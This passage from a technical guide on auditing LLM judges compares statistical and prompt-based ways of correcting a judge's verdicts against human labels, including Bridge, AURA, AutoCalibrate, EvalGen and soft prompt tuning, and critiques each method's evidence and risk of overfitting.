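Flipping a group of verdicts helps only if more than half of them are wrong. In the 1,000-verdict example, people agree with 60% of the unsure verdicts, so flipping all 200 would fix 80 errors and create 120. In the 100-item audit, most of the judge's passes and most of its fails were right, so flipping either group would also create more errors than it fixed. To correct a fairly good judge, the auditor has to find groups of verdicts that are mostly wrong, and can't identify those groups from the verdicts alone.

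Scores are easier to improve because recalibration can shift them towards human scores. Of the 17 methods Subasic and colleagues compared, 14 brought scores significantly closer to human ones, and the gap between small and large judges narrowed. But a rule that treats every 4 alike can't identify which 4s should have been 1s.

### A regression on the judge's probabilities

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a simple statistical correction called Bridge. It assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, which the judge distorts:

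judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the reply

For pass/fail verdicts, the judge's score is the log-odds of the probability it gives to "pass". The human score is unknown, but rearranging the equation gives (judge's score − γ × features) / β. The auditor can therefore fit β, γ and a cutoff by logistic regression on the human labels. The predicted chance that a person passes the reply is

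1 / (1 + e^−(human score − cutoff))

Suppose a fit without features gives β = 2 and a cutoff of 0.6. If the judge gives a reply a 70% chance of passing, the log-odds are 0.85, and dividing by β gives a human score of 0.42. The predicted chance that a human would pass the reply is then 46%, so the pass becomes a fail. If the judge gives 90%, the predicted chance is 62% and the pass stands. The correction flips every pass below 77%, which makes a lenient judge stricter. Without features, this is the same calculation as Platt scaling.

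Features let the correction vary between replies. If the judge undervalues long replies, γ for length might be −0.4 per standard deviation. For a reply one standard deviation longer than average, the 70% pass now has a human score of 0.62 and a predicted chance of 51%, so the pass stands.

Scores from 1 to 5 need several cutoffs, and so do comparisons that allow ties. Bridge first finds the underlying scores and cutoffs that best reproduce the judge's probabilities, then fits the human labels as before. For judges that reason before answering, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the probabilities by running the judge 50 times on each item.

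The experiments covered six judges, including GPT-4.1, on rated responses from BigGen Bench and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge had better accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy (a penalty for putting low probability on the human label) than the raw judges. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also beat the raw judges on all three measures. Bridge was never worse than this baseline and was clearly better on BigGen Bench. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, putting up to 80 labelled examples in the prompt improved the judge only slightly.

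The judge's probabilities are less helpful when it picks between two answers. If the judge has no position bias, there is no reason to require more confidence for one answer than for the other, so a verdict at 60% confidence stays on the same side of 50% after any sensible recalibration. Flipping the verdict therefore requires information about the answers. Consistent with this, adding features improved accuracy more clearly on Chatbot Arena than on BigGen Bench.

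Identifying the features that judges and people value differently takes many more labels than improving predictions does. With the full data, Maia Polo and colleagues found that, relative to people, all six judges undervalued long responses on both datasets and overvalued bold text on Chatbot Arena. On BigGen Bench, the analysis recovered only 14% of the differences that were significant in the full data when it used a tenth of the labels (fewer than 300), and 60% when it used half.

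The explanations can also be wrong. When the researchers told a judge to mark down responses with headers, the fitted bias was −1.0 for headers and −3.1 for lists. An auditor who read those numbers as causes would have concluded that the judge mainly penalized lists, and told the developer to fix that.

### How far to lean on the judges

An auditor with several judges and many items to rank can combine the judges' verdicts with the human ones. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) first estimate how strongly each judge favours the answer shown first, which they can do without human labels if the order of answers varies enough. They then look for the few patterns of preference that the judges share, and use human comparisons to learn how people's preferences relate to those patterns.

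This saves labels because people have to pin down only a few numbers instead of a score for every item. But if human preferences don't quite fit the judges' patterns, an error remains however many labels arrive. Cai and colleagues show that relying on the judges' patterns beats using human comparisons alone when, approximately,

number of human comparisons × misfit < (number of items − 1 − number of patterns) / 2

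where the misfit is the extra prediction loss that remains with unlimited labels. With 50 items, one shared pattern and a misfit of 0.02, the judges help up to about 1,200 human comparisons. The auditor doesn't know the misfit in advance, so DIAL chooses the weight on the judges by estimating how well each fit would predict a human comparison left out of it.

### Learning from confirmed verdicts and similar items

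Other methods look for mistakes by comparing unchecked verdicts with ones people have checked. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from known positives and a pool of unlabelled items, with no known negatives. In an audit, the positives are verdicts a person has confirmed, and the pool contains right and wrong verdicts.

This is possible if the confirmed verdicts are a random sample of all the right ones. In the 1,000-verdict example, 880 verdicts are right. Suppose people have confirmed 88 of them, or 10%. If they have confirmed 6% of some type of verdict, then about 6% / 10% = 60% of that type are right. However, the sample is no longer random if the auditor checks doubtful verdicts first. A purely positive-unlabelled method would also ignore the known negatives, which are the verdicts people checked and rejected.

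A second idea is to spread human labels to similar items. If a person rejects the judge's verdict on a refund reply, the judge has probably made the same mistake on similar replies. Label propagation spreads the labels by repeatedly passing them between neighbouring items. It fails if similarity is based on topic and the judge's mistakes have little to do with topic.

### How AURA works

*AURA* combines both ideas for pairwise comparisons without ties. For each comparison, it estimates an agreement label, which is 1 if the person prefers the same answer as the judge and 0 if not. Because there are only two options, a label of 0 means the right verdict is the answer the judge didn't choose. The method starts from a small set of verdicts that people have confirmed, then repeats the following steps.

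**Features.** A reward model, trained to score answers as people would, turns each answer into a list of numbers. AURA subtracts the list for the answer the judge rejected from the list for the one it preferred. The reward model doesn't change.

The encoder, a small neural network, compresses these features (to 16 numbers in the main configuration) and outputs p, a first estimate of the chance that the verdict is right. It trains on the human labels and on AURA's most confident estimates from the previous round. Two penalties keep the compressed features of similar comparisons close together and limit how much those of trusted comparisons change between rounds.

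**Trust score.** AURA then adds up the evidence:

trust = λ₁ × log-odds of p + λ₂ × (2 × neighbourhood − 1) + λ₃ × (2 × anchor − 1) + λ₄ × (2 × inflow − 1) + constant

The logistic function converts the total into a probability. The anchor term is higher if the comparison looks more like confirmed verdicts than rejected ones. Inflow is the support the comparison received from trusted verdicts in the previous round. The neighbourhood term is high when p is close to the neighbours' p, even if all of these values are low. For example, if the encoder gives a verdict and all its neighbours a 10% chance of being right, the term raises trust in the verdict even though it is probably wrong by the encoder's estimate.

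**Transport.** This step adjusts only the uncertain comparisons. Each trusted verdict, or positive anchor, divides a limited amount of support among the uncertain comparisons most similar to it, and each rejected verdict does the same with opposition. The update is

raised estimate = estimate + step × positive inflow × (1 − estimate)

new estimate = raised estimate − step × negative inflow × raised estimate

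Suppose comparisons A, B and C each have an estimate of 45%. The positive anchors are P, which a person confirmed, and Q, which AURA accepted without a human check. Their confidences are 0.9 and 0.6, so P supplies 60% of the support and Q supplies 40%. A person has rejected one verdict, N. Let total support and total opposition each be 1, and let both step sizes be 0.5.

| | Share of P's support | Share of Q's support | Positive inflow | Negative inflow from N | New estimate |
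|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 0.62 | 0.10 | 59% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 44% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.60 | 34% |

A's positive inflow is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. This raises its estimate to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.62, and the opposition lowers it to 0.62 − 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.62 = 0.59. AURA would now keep the judge's verdict on A and flip the other two.

Transport favours the judge in two ways. Unchecked verdicts like Q can spread support, but only verdicts that a person rejected can spread opposition. AURA also carries the positive inflow into the next round's trust score and discards the negative inflow.

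**Query rule.** AURA ranks the unchecked comparisons by a weighted sum of four quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sends the top ones to a person:

- how close the estimate is to 50%, calculated as 1 − |2 × estimate − 1|
- p × (1 − p) × (squared length of the encoder's output + 1), a measure of how much the label could change the encoder's fit
- how different the comparison is from every comparison already checked
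- its positive inflow

**Stopping rule.** After each round, AURA measures the average change in the estimates, the share of estimates that crossed 50%, the average change in inflow and the number of new human labels. It stops when at least three of the four stay below set limits for several rounds, or when it runs out of rounds or labels. It then keeps verdicts with estimates of at least 50% and flips the rest.

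### Results on simulated and real comparisons

The simulations contain 640 examples from two overlapping groups, one representing right verdicts and the other wrong verdicts. Accuracy rose from 73.75% to between 84.19% and 85.41%, depending on whether errors and human checks were spread evenly or concentrated in some regions.

The starting figure of 73.75% is the accuracy of a labelling rule, not of a judge. Of the 640 examples, 160 were known to be right, 168 were right but unlabelled, and 312 were wrong. Marking the known 160 as right and the rest as wrong gives exactly (160 + 312) / 640 = 73.75%. In the best setting, AURA changed 39.53% of these labels, or about 253. For accuracy to rise by 11.66 points, about 164 of the changes must have been correct and 89 incorrect. If the starting labels were as described, AURA found nearly all of the 168 unlabelled right verdicts but also accepted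 about 89 of the 312 wrong ones, which would matter to an auditor trying to catch mistakes.

The gains depended on the two groups being far enough apart. When the researchers halved the distance between them and used many dimensions, AURA made the labels less accurate than they were at the start.

For the real-data tests, the researchers used human preferences from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. These are the results on coding questions, averaged over five runs:

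| Judge | Comparisons | Judge alone | After AURA (range over runs) | Human labels | Net verdicts corrected per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2,949 | 63.92% | 67.20% (2.00 points) | 101 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2,971 | 63.24% | 66.27% (1.55) | 102 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,820 | 63.55% | 67.17% (2.84) | 97 | 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 8,240 | 50.29% | 72.91% (0.61) | 262 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8,884 | 53.73% | 77.74% (9.78) | 279 | 7.7 |

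Results were similar on maths and factual questions, where the three stronger judges gained 2 to 4 points and the two weaker ones gained 21 to 24.

Simpler methods did badly on the same features. With 590 labels, logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, label propagation and a positive-unlabelled method all made GPT-5.4's coding verdicts less accurate, some slightly and others by a lot. Label propagation was especially erratic. With 77 labels on MT-Bench, its accuracy for GPT-5.4-mini varied by 52 points between runs.

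The Qwen result is hard to explain. The Qwen judge agreed with people 53.73% of the time, barely better than chance, so AURA had to predict human preferences almost from scratch. It got 77.74% of them right with 279 labels, while a random forest with 7,107 labels got 60.30%. The corrected Qwen verdicts were also far more accurate than the corrected GPT-5.4 ones, although the two sets of comparisons differ. AURA's features come from a model trained to predict human preferences, but the paper omits an obvious control, which is how often that model's own choices matched people's. Until someone runs that control and reproduces the result, an auditor with a judge this weak should try a stronger judge first.

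### Where the gain comes from

Much of the gain for the stronger judges may come from correcting the checked verdicts. AURA sets each checked comparison to its human label, and its published counts of flipped verdicts are consistent with accuracy calculated over all comparisons, including the checked ones. For GPT-5.4, 101 labels produced a gain of 3.28 points, or about 97 more correct verdicts. A person checking 101 verdicts at random would correct about 36 mistakes, which alone would raise accuracy to 65.2%. AURA chooses doubtful verdicts to check, so it should find more mistakes. If half of those it chose were wrong, people corrected about 50 directly, leaving a net gain of 46 among the 2,848 unchecked verdicts, or 1.6 points.

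The baselines can't have received the same credit. With it, a baseline that had labels on 80% of the comparisons would have scored at least 80%, but the random forest scored only 64.10% for GPT-5.4 with that many labels. This matters less for Qwen, because 279 labels can directly account for at most 3.1 of the 24 points.

The researchers also removed parts of AURA one at a time and in combination, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points:

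| Version | AURA chooses what people check | Random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | +3.33 | +2.80 |
| Trust score uses only p | +3.26 | +3.12 |
| Untrained encoder | +1.17 | +2.59 |
| Untrained encoder, trust score uses only p | +0.96 | +2.48 |
| No transport | −10.14 | −10.39 |

Choosing what to check, instead of checking at random, added only half a point, small next to the 2.84-point range between runs for this judge. With an untrained encoder, random checks did better than chosen ones. Combining random checks, an untrained encoder and the simplest trust score achieved three quarters of the full gain.

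Removing transport cut accuracy to 53.40%, and the paper concludes that transport plays an important role in stabilising the method. But the version without transport flipped 2,250 of the 2,820 verdicts, and keeping all the judge's original verdicts would have scored 63.55%. Without transport, the inflow is presumably zero everywhere, so the inflow term subtracts λ₄ from every trust score. That can't fully explain the flips, because the version whose trust score uses only p flipped even more verdicts without transport. In both versions, the rest of the system labels most verdicts wrong, and transport counteracts this. A fair test of whether transport adds information would retune the other settings after removing it.

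The AURA paper calls those settings a "selected best-combo" for the experiment's 16 datasets but doesn't explain how they were selected. If they were chosen for their accuracy on the test comparisons, the reported gains are too high. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) warns of a related problem in many positive-unlabeled learning methods, whose settings are chosen using labelled negatives that a real user wouldn't have.

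AURA's theorems don't resolve these doubts. The convergence theorem assumes that the estimates and inflows change less in each round than in the one before, apart from disturbances with a finite total, and concludes that the changes shrink to zero. The loop could meet these assumptions and still converge to the wrong labels. Another theorem shows that transport reduces error, but it assumes that comparisons close together have the same agreement label. Since the label is either 0 or 1, every right verdict would have to be at least some minimum distance from every wrong one. The paper says that the boundary between right and wrong verdicts is less clear in real data.

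### Choosing and checking a correction

Nobody has compared AURA with Bridge on the same data. The two papers' logistic regression baselines gave opposite results, probably because their inputs differed. Bridge's used a few probabilities from the judge, which 20 labels can partly calibrate. AURA's used many reward-model features, so with only 89 labels it could easily fit noise. AURA also doesn't use the judge's confidence, which often predicts mistakes well. An auditor with pass/fail verdicts or scores should therefore start with logistic regression, which takes minutes to fit and is easy to inspect.

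For any correction method, the cheapest test is to have people label a random sample of the unchecked verdicts the method would flip. The correction improves accuracy only if most of those flips are right. In the Gemini run with random checks, AURA flipped 153 verdicts, and the change in accuracy implies that 116 flips were right. If about 35 of those came directly from human labels, roughly 81 of the other 118 were right, or 69%. An auditor who labelled 40 such flips and found 31 right could be fairly confident that the true share was between 62% and 88%, and so that the correction helped. This test needs labels that AURA hasn't already used.

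## Rewriting or retraining the judge from its disagreements with people

AURA and the other corrections in the last section change individual verdicts but not the judge, so it will repeat its mistakes on new replies. If many of those mistakes share a cause, a developer can often do better by rewriting the judge's prompt or retraining the judge. The developer must first find out why the judge and the person disagreed, because a new prompt can fix only some disagreements.

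### Sorting the disagreements

The 100-item audit found 15 disagreements. Suppose the auditor reads them and sorts them like this:

| Cause | Example | Number | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The reply offers a refund after 40 days, and the judge's prompt omits the 30-day rule | 5 | Add the rule |
| Unclear criterion | The reply is correct but curt, and the instructions don't mention tone | 4 | Rewrite the criterion |
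| Judge error | The prompt contains the rule, but the judge miscounts the days | 3 | Add an example, or try a stronger model |
| Labelling error | The person overlooked a sentence in the reply | 1 | Correct the label |
| Legitimate difference of opinion | Staff read the criterion the same way but differ on whether an apology is adequate | 2 | Record the split and leave the judge alone |

A new prompt should fix the first nine and might fix the three judge errors. Trying to fix the last three could make the judge worse, because the developer would be instructing it to reproduce a slip or one person's taste.

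A second person can help tell the causes apart by labeling the disputed replies without seeing either decision. If both people reject the judge's verdict, the developer adds the relevant fact to the prompt and reruns the judge. A changed verdict suggests that the judge lacked information, while an unchanged one suggests that it made an error. If the two people disagree, the auditor asks how each interpreted the criterion. The second person should also label some replies on which the judge and the first person agreed, because correcting only the labels that conflict with the judge can raise its measured agreement but never lower it.

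In this example, the original criterion might be:

> Fail the reply if it is unhelpful or breaks our refund policy.

The revised version supplies the missing rule and settles the question of tone:

> Fail the reply if it promises a refund that our policy does not allow. Customers can claim a refund up to 30 days after delivery. A correct reply passes even if it is short or blunt. Fail it for tone only if it insults or blames the customer.

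Someone also has to regrade any earlier labels that the new wording affects.

Some judges' verdicts depend little on the grading criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and responses fixed but reversed the meaning of the criteria, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% flipped in one set of results and 32.2% in the other. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. A developer can run the same test on a few replies before using labels to improve the wording.

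### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

A language model can also draft the criteria. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced an early system that does this, AutoCalibrate, in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*. GPT-4 read a few human-rated examples at a time and inferred the scoring rules behind them. The system kept the drafts that brought GPT-4's scores closest to the human ones, showed GPT-4 the examples on which those drafts still failed, and asked for rewrites. It then chose the best version overall. Adding the criteria raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.578 to 0.638 on one set of news summaries, from 0.493 to 0.529 on another (SummEval), and from 0.643 to 0.703 on two tests of factual consistency. The paper did not test whether a person could quickly write equally good criteria. AutoCalibrate used the same labels to draft, filter and choose the criteria,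 and the paper describes no separate test set.

AutoCalibrate needs a labelled set from the start. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, start with none and choose what to label as they go:

1. The judge scores every unlabelled item at four temperature settings, which control how random its output is, and on five rewordings of the text. The variance across temperatures plus the variance across rewordings is the item's uncertainty.
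2. A clustering algorithm sorts the items into five groups with similar text.
3. An optimiser picks a batch of items that are uncertain and come from varied groups.
4. People label the batch, and the judge scores it with the current prompt.
5. A second call to the same model compares the judge's scores with the human labels and describes what is wrong with the prompt. A third call rewrites it.
6. The loop repeats until the label budget runs out.

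In step 3, each item gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the optimiser maximises

λ × sum of (weight × uncertainty) + (1 − λ) × diversity

where diversity is the entropy of the mix of groups, and λ sets the balance between the two. The weights can't add up to more than the batch size, and further constraints set minimum levels of uncertainty and coverage of each group. This is a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the best weights without getting stuck on a merely good solution. The method then labels the items with the largest weights.

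Suppose the batch size is four and λ is 0.5. The four most uncertain replies are all about refunds, so they would probably expose the same missing rule. Their total uncertainty is 2.0 and their diversity is zero, so they score 1.0. Another batch has two replies about refunds, one about delivery, and one about accounts. Its total uncertainty is only 1.6, but its diversity is 1.04, so it scores 1.32 and is selected.

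Zhen and colleagues tested the method on SummEval and on their own company's dataset of health-coaching conversations, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3 70B as judges. They used 60% of each dataset for tuning and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over five runs. After five rounds, with about 16% of the tuning items labelled, the method had cut the judge's squared error substantially. Random selection and a method that picks typical items needed labels on 32% to 50% of the tuning items to match that. The paper doesn't give label counts. If the experiment used all 1,600 SummEval summaries, five rounds took about 160 labels, and the alternatives needed roughly 310 to 480.

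The saving shrinks as labelling continues, and the methods end up with similar errors. In some experiments the error rose again in later rounds, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. They recommend stopping at around the fifth round, but don't mention using a validation set to choose the stopping point. If they chose it using the test results, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

It is also unclear how much the uncertainty signal contributes. The paper never tests uncertainty and diversity separately, and its pseudocode contains a line that generates the uncertainty scores at random. That line is probably a leftover placeholder, since the text describes the variance calculation in detail. Calculating the variance takes nine judge calls per unlabelled item in every round, so a developer with a large pool could reasonably try diversity alone first.

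### Criteria that change during grading

Both methods assume that people apply the same standard throughout labeling, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that they often don't. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria for a developer's application and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks.

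With 16 graded outputs per task, EvalGen did at least as well as SPADE, a fully automated system that had all the labels. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On medical transcripts, each system caught only a third of the bad outputs.

Nine practitioners then tried EvalGen. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but changed those criteria as they graded. Some also changed earlier grades, and even those who had graded first kept revising their criteria as they saw more outputs. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, the practitioners gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7, with individual ratings from 1 to 6.

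If a labeller's standard shifts after 50 replies, a prompt optimiser will tune the prompt to both the old standard and the new one. To avoid this, the labeller can grade a first batch to settle the criteria (one EvalGen user suggested at least 20 examples), then regrade it once the criteria are stable. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated the same control ideas in two waves, and the researchers subtracted each person's change on those ideas from that person's later ratings of new ones. An auditor can likewise include old replies in each new batch to check whether people still give them the same labels.

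Later tools build in this revision. *EvalAssist* (2025) lets users test and rewrite criteria until satisfied with the results, and uses position bias to indicate uncertainty. Attune, the tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives scoring rules from examples instead of asking for criteria in advance. It compares outputs within and between score levels to find what separates a 3 from a 4.

### Changes that need no human labels

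One shortcut is to rewrite the criteria that several LLM judges disagree about. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment*, a preregistered experiment with five judges. They split the criteria for three datasets into 75 clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the ones the judges disagreed about most. As a control, they had the same model edit an equal number of other clauses.

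On SummEval, the targeted edits raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the control edits barely raised it. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). The other two datasets showed no clear improvement in either kind of agreement. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher with the control edits than with the targeted ones, though the differences could be due to chance. Clarifying a clause can evidently lead judges to interpret it the same way as each other but not the way people do.

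*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) lets a judge revise its own instructions during an evaluation. In its method, Learning While Evaluating, the judge uses a general prompt to write specific instructions for each comparison. It then critiques its decision and updates the general prompt. A selective version does this only for pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places.

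With GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks of answers about images, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, VL-RewardBench | Accuracy, Multimodal RewardBench | Text processed, relative to fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 62.9% | 80.8% | 1.0 |
| Majority of five runs | 62.7% | 82.8% | 5.0 |
| TextGrad, which tunes a prompt on labelled data | 73.0% | 82.1% | 4.4 |
| Learning While Evaluating, every pair | 74.5% | 79.9% | 10.9 |
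| Learning While Evaluating, inconsistent pairs only | 67.6% | 83.6% | 3.9 |

The selective version can't correct a verdict that is wrong in both orders. On VL-RewardBench, the fixed-prompt judge gave consistent verdicts on 80.1% of pairs and was right in both orders on 52.9%, so it was wrong in both orders on 27.2%. The selective version raised the share right in both orders to 64.8%, but the share wrong in both orders also rose slightly, to 29.2%. Many newer judges rarely change their verdict after a swap, which would leave the method little to learn from. The method also worked poorly with a weaker open model, which often failed to write valid instructions.

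*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested simpler changes on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, in which the judge scores four answers and must give the right one the highest score. Adding one sentence about what matters for the type of question, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no extra cost. Averaging eight scores per answer raised it to 81.5% at five times the cost, and doing both raised it to 83.6%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with 85.8% at 1.3 times the baseline cost, but it reached 84.8% without the extra sentence. Averaging only three scores gave about 70% of the gain from averaging eight.

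Much of this improvement comes from breaking ties, which Lail and Markham count as errors. With one score per answer, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of examples and was outright wrong on only 7.9%. The extra sentence raised accuracy by three points and reduced ties by the same amount. Averaging eight scores reduced ties to 4.5% but raised outright errors to 14.0%. If each tie counted as half right, the baseline would score about 82% and the eight-score average about 84%. Averaging is therefore most useful for judges that give whole-number scores and often tie. A pass/fail judge may gain much less.

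### Training a soft prompt

A developer with thousands of labels and an open model can train the judge. Soft prompt tuning does this without changing the model. A language model converts each piece of text in its prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. Soft prompt tuning adds extra vectors before the text and adjusts them until the judge's scores match the human ones. The learned vectors needn't correspond to words, so people can't read them as instructions.

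Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained 32 such vectors for each combination of four open models and three qualities of shopping chatbots' replies (bias, toxicity and personalization). They used 9,615 examples for training and 1,941 for testing, each rated by three people. Agreement rose in all 12 combinations. With Qwen 3.5 9B, the tuned judge beat both GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three qualities.

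Some of the gains look dramatic because the starting points were so bad. On bias, Qwen 3.5 0.8B went from an alpha of −0.762, which is worse than chance, to 0.746. Llama 3.1 8B had scored toxicity partly on a reversed scale, and reversing its scores was enough to raise its alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. Giving Qwen 3.5 9B the full guidelines written for the human annotators, with no training, raised its alpha on toxicity from −0.398 to 0.757. The soft prompts did better still, but the full guidelines are worth trying first.

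Janusko and colleagues tried two starting points for the vectors and reported whichever did better on the test set. With only two options and nearly 2,000 test examples, this can't have inflated the results much, and most of the gains persisted when they repeated the training. The toxicity prompts also improved agreement on an unrelated dataset, ToxiGen, where the best alpha was 0.619. However, the study doesn't show how well the method could work with a few hundred labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32 vectors contain 131,072 adjustable numbers, enough to fit the quirks of a small label set very closely.

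### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Written prompts can overfit too. An optimiser may add instructions that suit only the replies it has seen. Choosing between prompts causes a second problem, even if none of them contains such instructions. Suppose a developer has 20 prompts that would each agree with people on 80% of all replies, and scores them on the same 50 labels. Each score has a standard error of 5.7 points, so some prompts will look better than others by luck, and the developer will pick the luckiest. The winner's score is too high by about

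standard error × √(1 − correlation) × expected maximum of that many standard normal values

where the correlation measures how far the prompts tend to be right on the same items. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum for 20 prompts is 1.87 and the excess is 7.5 points. The developer would report about 88% agreement for a judge whose true figure is 80%.

| Equally good prompts compared | Excess with 25 labels | Excess with 50 labels | Excess with 100 labels |
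|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 points | 4.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 10.6 points | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 60 | 13.1 points | 9.3 points | 6.6 points |

Automatic methods compare many versions of the judge's prompt. For summaries, AutoCalibrate drafted 60 sets of criteria for each quality before it began rewriting them. Choosing the prompt with the highest score is still reasonable, because it is probably one of the better ones, but that score is a poor estimate of how well the prompt will do on new items.

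Lail and Markham, for example, tuned a formula for blending the scores of a small and a large model. The formula reached 83.2% accuracy on the data used to tune it but 80.2% on held-out examples, slightly below the 81.5% from averaging the large model's scores without tuning.

### Dividing 200 labels

With 200 labels, a reasonable division is:

| Labels | Purpose | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
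| 100 | Final test | At random from the whole pool, before any tuning |
| 60 | Finding mistakes and writing prompts | About 45 varied, uncertain verdicts and 15 random confident ones |
| 40 | Choosing between two finalists | At random from the items on which they differ |

The developer can read the 60 tuning items as often as necessary, and should use them to narrow the candidates to two prompts. The 40 selection labels compare the two more precisely if they are all for replies on which the prompts give different verdicts, as in the earlier comparison of two judges. If the prompts differ on 20% of replies, this reduces the standard error of the difference between their rates of agreement with people from about 7 percentage points to about 3.

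The final test needs a random sample (or a stratified one with the right weights) because the judge's performance on uncertain verdicts doesn't show its performance on the rest. Suppose a new prompt in the 1,000-verdict example raises agreement on the unsure items from 60% to 80% but lowers it on the confident ones from 95% to 88%. A test on only the unsure items would show a gain of 20 points, even though overall agreement would have fallen from 88% to 86.4%. Reweighting can't correct for this if the labels were chosen by the method of Zhen and colleagues, because it takes the top-ranked items and gives the rest no chance of selection.

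Even 100 test labels give only a rough estimate of how much the judge improved. The auditor runs the old and new versions on the same 100 items. Suppose they differ on 15, and people agree with the new version on 11 of those. The estimated gain is seven points, but a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time if the versions were equally good. If the developer rewrites the judge again after a disappointing result, the next version needs new test labels.

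Smaller test sets can show very little. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 labelled questions as examples in the judge's prompt and ten to test it. The judge's alignment with people, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Each score could be 0, 0.5 or 1, so with ten questions this gain is equivalent to correcting little more than one score per criterion by half a point.

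### A prompt tuned on 540 labels

A study from September 2026 shows what a held-out set can reveal. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, used a judge to rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text reported a set of facts. They labelled 540 texts, extending their guidelines whenever they met an unclear case, and went through the scores again once the guidelines were complete. They then repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview closer to these labels. After fixing the prompt, they labelled another 108 texts and tested five judges on both sets:

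| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning texts | Weighted kappa, 108 held-out texts | Same score as the person, tuning / held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% / 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% / 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% / 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% / 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% / 48.1% |

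Weighted kappa penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Only DeepSeek got much worse on the held-out texts, and Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting. The other judges matched the human score slightly more often on these texts than on the earlier ones, so the new texts can't have been much harder in general. With 108 texts, chance could explain DeepSeek's drop in exact matches. But the fall in its kappa is large and consistent with overfitting, since the researchers had tuned the prompt only to DeepSeek's mistakes.

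The researchers balanced both sets by language, model size and type of fact, and chose texts partly by DeepSeek's initial scores to avoid getting mostly perfect ones. Because the held-out set was therefore not a random sample, the table compares the judges fairly well but doesn't measure their agreement with people over the full set of about 102,000 texts. Each text also had only one final human label.

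In a further test, the researchers reran DeepSeek with the same prompt on the 540 texts. 11.1% of its scores changed, and its kappa fell from 0.592 to 0.568. Adding a line that disclosed whether the facts were true, altered or invented changed 23.5% of the scores and lowered kappa to 0.499. Kimi's agreement barely changed. Because a judge's scores can vary even when the prompt stays the same, developers should rerun the old prompt before crediting a small gain to a new one.

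The researchers tested whether models report facts less faithfully when the facts contradict what the models learned in training. They chose Kimi as their main judge because Claude Opus 5 was too expensive to run on every text. The effect was 0.049 points on the five-point scale by Kimi's ratings and 0.177 by DeepSeek's.

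## Reports from judges in use

Kochelka and colleagues labelled 540 texts by hand to tune one prompt. A company that runs a judge every day would have to repeat such work whenever the judge or the system it grades changed. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to do without hand labels. Their judge grades code changes written by an AI agent and helps decide which ones human reviewers see. AutoRefine labels each change by whether it passes tests and whether engineers merge or abandon it, which the company's workflow already records.

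### Rewriting a prompt to match outcomes

Like the prompt optimisers in the last section, AutoRefine works in a loop:

1. The judge grades about 125 training changes with the current prompt.
2. The system compares the verdicts with the outcomes using Scott's π, a chance-corrected measure much like kappa. (The 100-item audit has a π of 0.395 and a kappa of 0.405.)
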